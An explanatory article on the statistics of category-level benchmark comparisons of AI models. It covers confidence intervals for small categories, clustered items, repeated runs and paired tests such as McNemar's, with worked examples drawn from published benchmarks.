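# How label errors and small samples limit category-level comparisons of AI models

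## Category scores, answer keys and the terms needed to compare models

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, used to measure how well an AI model performs. Researchers score each response by comparing it with the answer key, which holds the reference answer or label for every item. If responses are too free-form for simple matching, a person or a second language model makes the comparison. The main result is usually one score over all the items, but many reports also give a separate score for each subject, skill or type of harm. A category is a named group of items with its own score, and a category breakdown is the list of these scores.

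Category scores can reveal differences between models that the average hides, but each score is based on far fewer items. A benchmark with thousands of items may have only a few dozen in the category a reader cares about. Some answers in the key are wrong, and some labels are matters of judgment. A reader comparing two models therefore needs to know how small a difference the category scores can reliably show.

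### Who uses a breakdown, and how many items it rests on

People choosing a model for a particular job are the obvious audience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions in six domains and 42 topics. That makes 1,000 questions per domain on average, and about 143 per topic. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so bad guesses cost a model something. At the test's release in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues concluded that people should choose a model by use case and not by its overall rank. They also published a tenth of the questions, and for that public set they warn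 readers off domain and topic results altogether, because it is too small. (A tenth works out at about 14 questions per topic.)

HarmBench is a widely used safety benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Evaluators send each request to a model and record how often the model complies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, lists the category sizes: 100 requests on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 65 on illegal activities, 65 on misinformation, 56 on chemical and biological harm, 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. In the smallest category, each response accounts for 4.5 percentage points of a model's score.

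Developers use safety scores for each category to decide where a model needs more training. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose three models with similar overall rates of unsafe responses, from 18.6% to 20.9%, and found that their rates on radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. They present such differences as a guide for targeted safety work. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had companies with different policies in mind. A company that allows its model to give legal advice, for example, can ignore that category and look at the ones that concern it.

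Governments also compare models by domain. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated a Chinese model in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The mathematics benchmarks have 30, 55 and 58 problems, one software benchmark has 489, and the test of safeguards against cyber misuse has 30 malicious requests.

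The table compares some of these sizes. It also includes GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI output with the work of human professionals.

| Benchmark | Source | Categories | Items in each | Weight of one item in its category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, full set | Jackson and colleagues | 42 topics | about 143 on average | 0.7% |
| AA-Omniscience, public set | Jackson and colleagues | 42 topics | about 14 on average | 7% |
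| GDPval, full set | Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | 30 | 3.3% |
| GDPval, public subset | Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | 5 | 20% |
| HarmBench | Zhang | 7 types of harm | 22 to 100 | 1% to 4.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie and colleagues | 44 types of request | 10 | 10% |
| DiagSafe (second level) | Li and colleagues | 34 types of harm | about 103 on average | 1% |

### Three claims that sound alike

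In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,200 items in 20 categories of 60, and two models, A and B, answer every item. Their results in one category are as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 31 | 14 | 45 |
| A wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Model A scores 45 out of 60 (75%) and model B scores 36 out of 60 (60%), a gap of nine items, or 15 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 19 discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On the other 41 items, both models are right or both are wrong.

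Someone reporting these numbers might make any of three claims. Here, $a$ and $b$ are the two models' accuracies in this category, and $a'$ and $b'$ are their accuracies on the remaining 1,140 items.

- "A beats B in this category" means that $a > b$.
- "A's lead is larger here than elsewhere" means that $a - b > a' - b'$.
- "This category is A's weakest" means that $a$ is lower than A's accuracy in each of the other 19 categories. B doesn't come into it.

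One of these can easily be true without the others. If A leads B by 15 points in every category, A beats B in this one, but its lead is no different here than elsewhere. If A leads by 15 points here and by 25 elsewhere, A still beats B here, but this is a category where B does comparatively well. A's 75% could also be the lowest of its twenty scores and still be well above B's highest.

Someone buying a model for legal work only needs to know whether A beats B on law, which is a plain win. Someone who says that A specializes in law is claiming an unusually large lead, and has to show that A's lead over B is larger in law than elsewhere. That comparison involves the error on four accuracies instead of two. Published findings include both kinds of claim. Jackson and colleagues' report that Grok 4 leads in health is a plain win. Their observation that Grok 4 Fast ranks seventh in science, engineering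 and mathematics but sixteenth overall is a larger-lead claim, expressed in ranks. Li and colleagues chose models with similar overall rates, which makes the two claims nearly coincide, because if two models are about level over the whole benchmark, any real gap in one category is also an unusual one.

A model's weakest category may simply be the hardest one, because categories differ in difficulty. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's work on benchmark statistics, gives difficulty estimates from 22 models, and the chemistry questions were particularly hard for them. A developer who finds that chemistry is a model's worst subject on that test may therefore have learned something about the test but very little about the model. An apparent strength can also be common to most models.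 Xie and colleagues found that harassment was among the requests that models refused most often, with an average compliance rate of around 10% over 56 models, so a low rate there hardly distinguishes one model from the rest. The developer could instead ask whether the model falls behind *other models* by more in chemistry than it does in other subjects, but this is the larger-lead claim again and needs the same evidence.

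### Where the error comes from

Five things can push a category score away from the value it ought to have:

- The category contains one sample of the items it could have contained, and a different 60 would give a different score.
- A model can answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- Some entries in the answer key are simply wrong, which is one kind of annotation noise (differences between the recorded labels and the labels a careful process would settle on).
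- Some labels are subjective, meaning that careful annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken; the professionals who compared pieces of work for Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with one another 71% of the time.
- An LLM judge, a language model that grades the responses of other models, can misgrade them: Zhang gave one judge twelve versions of its instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses on copyright moved by 39.6 points.

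Adding items to a category reduces the error from sampling items and from run-to-run variation, but it does not correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or a key in which one answer in twenty is wrong. The usual measures of uncertainty leave out these errors because analysts compute them from the scores as graded.

### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage and resolution

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the quantity it estimates, over repeated samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A has an even chance of being right on a new question, the number it gets right out of 100 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. The standard error of its score is therefore 5 percentage points,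 so a difference of two questions could easily arise by chance and doesn't reliably show that B is better.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. For a 95% interval, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends going 1.96 standard errors to either side. The 95% refers to the method, not to any single interval. If evaluators drew new items and repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can differ from 95%. If the coverage is only 85%, users will be overconfident, and they won't be able to detect the problem from any single interval.

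Error bars on a chart can show either standard errors or confidence intervals, and readers should check which. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI uses standard errors on its bar charts of single benchmarks and 95% confidence intervals on its charts of capability over time. A bar extending one standard error to either side contains the true value only about two times in three. Both kinds of bar are wider when there are fewer items. In a 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute note that the model's overall cyber score has a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because it is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

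Statistical resolution is the smallest difference in performance that the data can reliably distinguish from chance. It differs from the step between one possible score and the next. In a category of 60 items, scores move in steps of 1.7 points, but a gap of 1.7 points between two models may be due to chance. In Wang's example the step is one point, and chance could easily produce a gap of two.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

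All these definitions refer to a true value, which could be either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider population of similar items that the benchmark represents.

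To see why generalized accuracy is harder to pin down, imagine that model A is perfectly consistent: it gets the same 45 items right, out of the 60, on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 75% (leaving aside errors in the key), with no uncertainty at all. Its generalized accuracy is still unknown, since another 60 items from the same population might include more of the sort that A fails. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, along these lines:

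$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the score and $n$ is the number of items. $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, and $\operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average run-to-run variation on a single item. Both terms contribute to the uncertainty in an estimate of generalized accuracy, but only the run-to-run term contributes when estimating benchmark accuracy. Evaluators can reduce the run-to-run term by running the model again and averaging, but they need more items to reduce the uncertainty from variation between items.

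NIST notes that some pairs of models in its GPQA-Diamond results may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Those intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include uncertainty from sampling questions, while benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed.

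Whether accuracy on the fixed set or generalized accuracy matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Wang gives two cases where only the fixed set counts: a driving test whose questions are public, and a list of particular open problems in mathematics. A developer checking that a new version still refuses the same 30 requests is arguably in the same position. But these are exceptions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. It argues that almost nobody cares about those 500 questions, and that people report the score because they expect it to hold for others. A law firm, for instance, will ask its model different questions from those in a benchmark's law category. For most uses of a breakdown, then, generalized accuracy is the target, and the wider interval is the one to report.

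Even then, the population of "similar items" is limited to what the process behind the benchmark would produce. For AA-Omniscience, an automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and Jackson and colleagues filtered them for difficulty. Li and colleagues had language models write all of their harmful prompts. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy on either benchmark covers further items from the same pipeline. Its standard error doesn't account for differences between those items and what lawyers or malicious users actually type.

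## The margin of error on one category score

Model A's 75% in the invented category comes from 45 right answers on 60 items. If those items are a random sample from a wider population of similar ones, the usual standard error of the score depends only on the score $\hat{p}$ and the number of items $n$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For A, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 60} = 0.056$, or 5.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval from 64% to 86%. Like the other intervals in this section, it is for generalized accuracy.

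The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items. The table shows how the margin grows as a category gets smaller.

| Items in the category | Standard error at 75% accuracy | 95% margin at 75% accuracy | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | ±26.8 | ±31.0 |
| 30 | 7.9 points | ±15.5 | ±17.9 |
| 60 | 5.6 points | ±11.0 | ±12.7 |
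| 200 | 3.1 points | ±6.0 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.7 | ±3.1 |

A score of 75% on all 1,200 items of the invented benchmark would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Splitting the items into 20 equal categories makes each margin $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as wide. The method also gives an impossible upper limit in the first row, where 75% plus 26.8 points is more than 100%.

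### Why the usual interval fails in small categories

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores closely follows that curve, whatever the individual scores look like. Statisticians call the resulting interval for a proportion the Wald interval. The theorem applies to large samples, and a category of 30 items may be too small, especially if the model gets nearly everything right.

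Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the category has 30 items. Its score can't be more than 5 points above the truth but can be more than 10 points below, so a symmetric curve fits the distribution of scores badly. The standard error formula also needs the true accuracy, which is unknown, so evaluators use the observed score instead. The standard error at the true accuracy is 4.0 points, but if the model is a little lucky and gets 29 items right, the formula gives 3.3, so a score that is too high gets an interval that is too narrow.

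In the extreme case, a model gets all 30 right, so $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ and the standard error are both zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 30 right about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}$), and each time the interval misses the true value. Across all possible scores, weighted by their probability, the "95%" interval contains this model's true accuracy only 78% of the time.

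Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed intervals for real results on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%. In a category of 60 items, any score above 94% but below 100% produces an interval that extends past 100%. At 57 out of 60, for instance, the upper end is 100.5%.

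### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

Edwin Wilson published a simple repair in 1927. The Wald method fixes the standard error at the observed score. Wilson's method instead goes through the possible true accuracies $\theta$, works out the standard error that each would imply, and keeps every $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors of the observed score. The limits are the solutions of

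$$(\hat{p}-\theta)^2 = z^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $\theta$, and solving it gives the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

For A's score of 45 out of 60, the center is 73.5% and the margin is 10.7 points, so the interval runs from 62.8% to 84.2%. The center is what A would score with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. This shifts the interval toward 50%, especially in smaller categories. The limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

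The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. If the model got $k$ items right, the lower limit $\theta_L$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or more right answers would happen just 2.5% of the time. The upper limit $\theta_U$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\theta_L^{\,i}(1-\theta_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\theta_U^{\,i}(1-\theta_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

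The upper limit is 100% for a perfect score, and the lower limit is 0% for a score of zero. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%. Because the number of right answers is always a whole number, the actual coverage is usually higher and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the results. The common choice treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining that with $k$ right answers out of $n$ gives a beta distribution,

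$$\theta \mid k \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1),$$

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Because this beta-binomial interval depends on a prior, it has a different meaning: given the prior and the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside. (Analysts can also build the prior from a model's results in other categories, a form of shrinkage.)

| Method | 45 of 60 right | 60 of 60 right |
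|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 64.0% to 86.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 62.8% to 84.2% | 94.0% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 62.1% to 85.3% | 94.0% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.7% to 84.2% | 94.1% to 99.96% |

The four methods agree to within about two points for A's score, but the choice between them matters a great deal for a perfect score. Safety categories often produce perfect scores, because a well-trained model may refuse every request. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when models step in to protect a user, has cells of 30 responses, and its Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 runs from 88.6% to 100%. By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses all 30 requests in a test of misuse safeguards might still comply with 11% of similar ones. HarmBench's smallest category has 22 requests, and a model that refuses all of them might still comply with 15%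 of similar ones.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, gives Wilson intervals for results based on 35 or 65 responses per model and question family. Even when a model has zero failures in 65 responses, the upper limit on its failure rate is 5.6%. For the families with 35 responses, the paper recommends treating the scores as a rough ordering, not as precise values.

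### How often each interval contains the true value

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. They then computed each method's interval for every set, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often it contained the true accuracy. They repeated this with five random seeds, and the coverage figures barely changed.

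The normal approximation's 95% intervals covered the true accuracy less than 95% of the time at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, coverage was 92.5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, also did badly. If a model answers all 60 questions correctly, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty, because every new sample also contains 60 right answers. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in the smallest sets, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

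This test favored the Bayesian interval because the simulated accuracies came from its own prior, which guaranteed correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of questions grew.

An average over all accuracies also hides how much worse the normal approximation is at high accuracy. By exact calculation, a 95% Wald interval based on 100 items covers the true accuracy 95% of the time when that accuracy is 70%, but only 88% of the time when it is 95%. This may explain why some later work finds little wrong with the approximation. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a post from the job site's engineers, simulated a model with 70% accuracy on 100 to 400 inputs. With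 200 inputs and five runs of each, the normal approximation had 94.7% coverage and a bootstrap had 95.2%. The post recommends the bootstrap as a general tool, which is reasonable at those sizes and that accuracy, but its results are weak evidence about a category with 30 items and a score of 97%.

Arawjo (2026) repeated the comparison with more methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The synthetic part used twelve success rates between 2% and 98%, so it included plenty of extreme cases. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on each full set as the true score.

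| Items | Wald, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Wald, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

On real results the Wald interval is much less bad than on the synthetic ones, and at 100 items it is nearly correct. But there isn't much of a case for keeping it: on the same real data, the Wilson intervals were on average only about 2% wider. Arawjo recommends Wilson for a single right-or-wrong score and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. (The disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is over their Bayesian method for paired comparisons of two models.)

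The Wilson interval's coverage can also be too low. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that it fell to 89% at worst, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The paper favors the closely related Agresti-Coull interval but considers any standard formula except Wald acceptable.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well enough when its assumptions hold. They still prefer the alternatives, because nobody can say in advance how many items the approximation needs, which depends on the score, and because the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. For category scores, this seems right. The only drawback is that the interval isn't symmetric around the score, so evaluators have to report two limits instead of one "plus or minus".

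### Items that share a source

All of these formulas, including Wilson's, treat the items as independent. But a reading-comprehension test may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them. Sixty such questions contain less information than sixty unrelated ones, and the formulas can't correct for that.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. An item's deviation is its score minus the average score. If $D_c$ is the sum of the deviations in cluster $c$ (here, a passage), the corrected standard error is

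$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

The standard error grows if the model tends to get all of a passage's items correct or all of them wrong, because the deviations within that cluster add up instead of canceling. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Variance is the square of the standard error, so these questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, a set of school reading tests with about three questions per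 passage, it rose by a factor of only 1.10.

A shorter formula from survey statistics is handy for planning. If each cluster has $m$ items and the scores within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is larger than for independent items by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose A's 60 items were five questions on each of 12 passages, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same passage. The variance of A's score would be 2.2 times what it would be with independent items, so the 60 items would give about as much precision as 27 independent ones. The standard error would be 8.3 points instead of 5.6.

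Clustering is hardest to correct in small categories, because they may have only a few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, Miller's formula also gave poor coverage when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well, though the simulated data came from that same model. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of clustering on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, so their coverage fell to 51%.

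Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, the counterpart of Miller's formula, and it reached 85% coverage with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, the same approach had 53% coverage for 40 tasks from two repositories and zero coverage for 40 tasks from one, because items from a single source contain no information about how much sources differ. Qiu therefore estimates $\rho$ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' public results, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.74 for variants of a template but typically 0.03 for tasks from the same repository, so an evaluator has to estimate it from results on the benchmark in question.

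### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

Evaluators who can't write more items can still run the model on the same ones again, which shrinks only the run-to-run part of the variance. With $K$ runs of each item, Miller's split becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1. Two thirds of the variance then comes from run-to-run variation. Averaging two runs per item reduces the total variance by a third, four runs by half, and six runs by five ninths. For a category of 60 items, the standard error is 6.5 points with one run, 5.3 with two, and 4.3 with six, and more runs cannot bring it below 3.7. One run on 120 items requires as many responses as two runs on 60 but gives a standard error of 4.6.

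Repeated runs help less when the model answers more consistently. Runs of the same item form a cluster, so the correlation $\rho$ also applies to them, and Indeed's engineers show that even unlimited runs cannot shrink an interval below $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its single-run width. Their estimates of $\rho$ from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, ranged from about 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 5%. They suggest starting with three to five runs.

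Three mistakes are easy to make here:

- **Counting runs as items.** Five runs on 60 items are not 300 independent results. Treating them that way would give A a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small for generalized accuracy. The right unit is the item's average over its runs. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, many trials shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals that were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated the trials as independent.
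- **Taking a majority vote.** If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every item, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. That is a different quantity, and in Indeed's simulation with three runs, intervals built on the vote contained the single-run accuracy only 6.7% of the time.
- **Turning down the temperature.** Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it makes runs agree. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the normal setting, and at temperature zero each becomes exactly 0 or 1. The run-to-run variation disappears, but the variance between items triples, and averaging can't reduce that part.

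Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, measured both run-to-run variation and sampling error on a benchmark adapted from a detective board game. The player reads an introduction, visits locations to collect clues, and answers questions about the case. The benchmark has 37 questions in 11 cases. An automated grader gives each answer 0 to 3 points, and a question's overall score is also higher if the player solves it early. Five complete runs of each of two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the sampling error with 37 questions is $0.89/\sqrt{37} = 0.15$. The combined standard error for a single run is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.17$.

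Averaging five runs would cut the 0.08 to about 0.04, and the combined error would still be 0.15. To halve the question-sampling error, Leelawat and Griffin would need about 148 questions. (If the 0.89 comes from single-run scores, it already includes some run-to-run variation, and 0.17 is slightly too high. Question sampling is the larger part either way.)

Ranking the models against five human players shows the same pattern. GPT-4.1 ranked at the 53rd percentile of estimated human performance. The 95% interval ran from the 45th to the 61st percentile when it included only run-to-run variation, and from the 34th to the 71st when it included only the choice of questions. Uncertainty about the humans widened the interval much further, and with all three sources included it ran from 0 to the 91st percentile.

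Even the 0.15 may be too small, because it was calculated as if the 37 questions were independent, and questions in the same case share a story and clues. With about 3.4 questions per case and a correlation of 0.3 between scores within a case (an invented figure), the sampling error would be about 0.19. More runs would not reduce that error, and adding questions about the same 11 cases would reduce it less than adding questions about new cases.

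## How large a gap between two models a category can detect

Model A's 95% Wilson interval in the invented category is 62.8% to 84.2%. Model B got 36 of the 60 items right, so its interval is 47.4% to 71.4%. The intervals overlap by almost nine points, but that isn't enough to conclude that the 15-point gap may well be chance. Checking for overlap is too strict a test even when two scores are unrelated, and these scores are related because both models answered the same 60 items.

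### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

Suppose first that A and B had answered different items. The errors in their scores would then be independent, and the standard error of the gap would be

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

With standard errors of 5.6 points for A and 6.3 for B, the standard error of the gap is 8.4 points. A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here, the gap must be at least 1.96 × 8.4, or about 17 points. But the two models' 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds $1.96 \times (\text{SE}_A + \text{SE}_B)$, which is about 23 points. Checking for overlap requires a larger gap because it adds the two errors in full, as if A always scored too low when B scored too high.

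*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to interpreting health surveys, explains that confidence intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, but intervals that overlap may or may not. Taking overlap to mean that there is no significant difference is an old mistake. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* includes it in a list of misinterpretations compiled in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

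### Comparing the models item by item

If the 60 items happen to be easy ones, both models score too high, and the shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The formula for separate sets of items ignores this. Miller gives the version that includes it, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' item scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

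For right-or-wrong scores there is a more direct route, which shows where the uncertainty comes from. Let $D$ be A's score minus B's score on a single item. It is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if the models are both right or both wrong. Call the probabilities of the first two outcomes $p_A$ and $p_B$. The average of $D$ is the gap, $\delta = p_A - p_B$. Since $D^2$ is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on every other item, the average of $D^2$ is the discordant share, $d = p_A + p_B$. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, so

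$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = d - \delta^2, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

In the invented category, $d$ is 19/60 and $\delta$ is 9/60, so the gap has a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 29 points. Without pairing, the interval would run from −1.5 to 31.5 points and include zero. Pairing reduces the variance by 31%, so two models tested on separate items would need about 87 items each to match this precision.

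The gain from pairing can be much larger when the models are similar. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. One form of compression changed a small Llama model's score on 9% of 25,282 items and lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two models' scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the same drop would not be significant.

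The items on which the models agree provide no evidence about which model is better, but they affect the size of the gap. If A and B had split 19 discordant items 14 to 5 in a category of 600, the evidence that A is better would be just as strong, but the gap would be only 1.5 points, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.9.

If items share a passage or other source, the differences $D$ will be correlated within each source, and the clustered formula applies to them as it does to single scores.

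### One result, several p-values

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the discordant items. If A and B are equally good, each of those items is equally likely to favor either model, so the split should look like 19 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities for 5 or fewer and doubles the result, to allow for a lead in either direction:

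$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{19}{k}\frac{1}{2^{19}} = 0.064$$

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split itself:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{19}{5}\frac{1}{2^{19}} = 0.064 - 0.022 = 0.041$$

An approximate version of the test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, here $9/\sqrt{19} = 2.06$, and compares the result with the normal curve. A "continuity correction" subtracts 1 from the difference first.

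| Method | p-value for 14 against 5 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation behind the 1-to-29 interval | 0.032 |
| McNemar, approximate | 0.039 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.041 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.064 |
| McNemar, approximate with continuity correction | 0.066 |
| Comparison that ignores pairing | 0.076 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.05, three of these methods find a significant difference and three don't. The versions of McNemar's test disagree because a count of items can only be a whole number. With 19 discordant items, the exact test requires a split of 15 to 4 or more, which equally good models produce only 1.9% of the time. Accepting 14 to 5 as well would raise that rate to 6.4%. No split gives a rate of exactly 5%, and the exact test always uses the stricter split.

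Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how much this strictness affects error rates. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. For 35 to 60 pairs, the average false positive rate was 2.1% for the exact test, 3.7% for the mid-p test and 4.4% for the approximate test. Across all scenarios, the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The approximate test's rate often did, though it stayed at or below 5.4%. The exact test also misses more real differences. It needed an average of 113 pairs to detect a 15-point gap as often as the mid-p test did with 104.

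Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction. Both are still used, for example in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which follows the common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction for 25 or more. Under that rule, the test is too strict for any number of discordant pairs. The mid-p test seems the better default for a category, unless the evaluator needs a guarantee that false positives stay below 5%.

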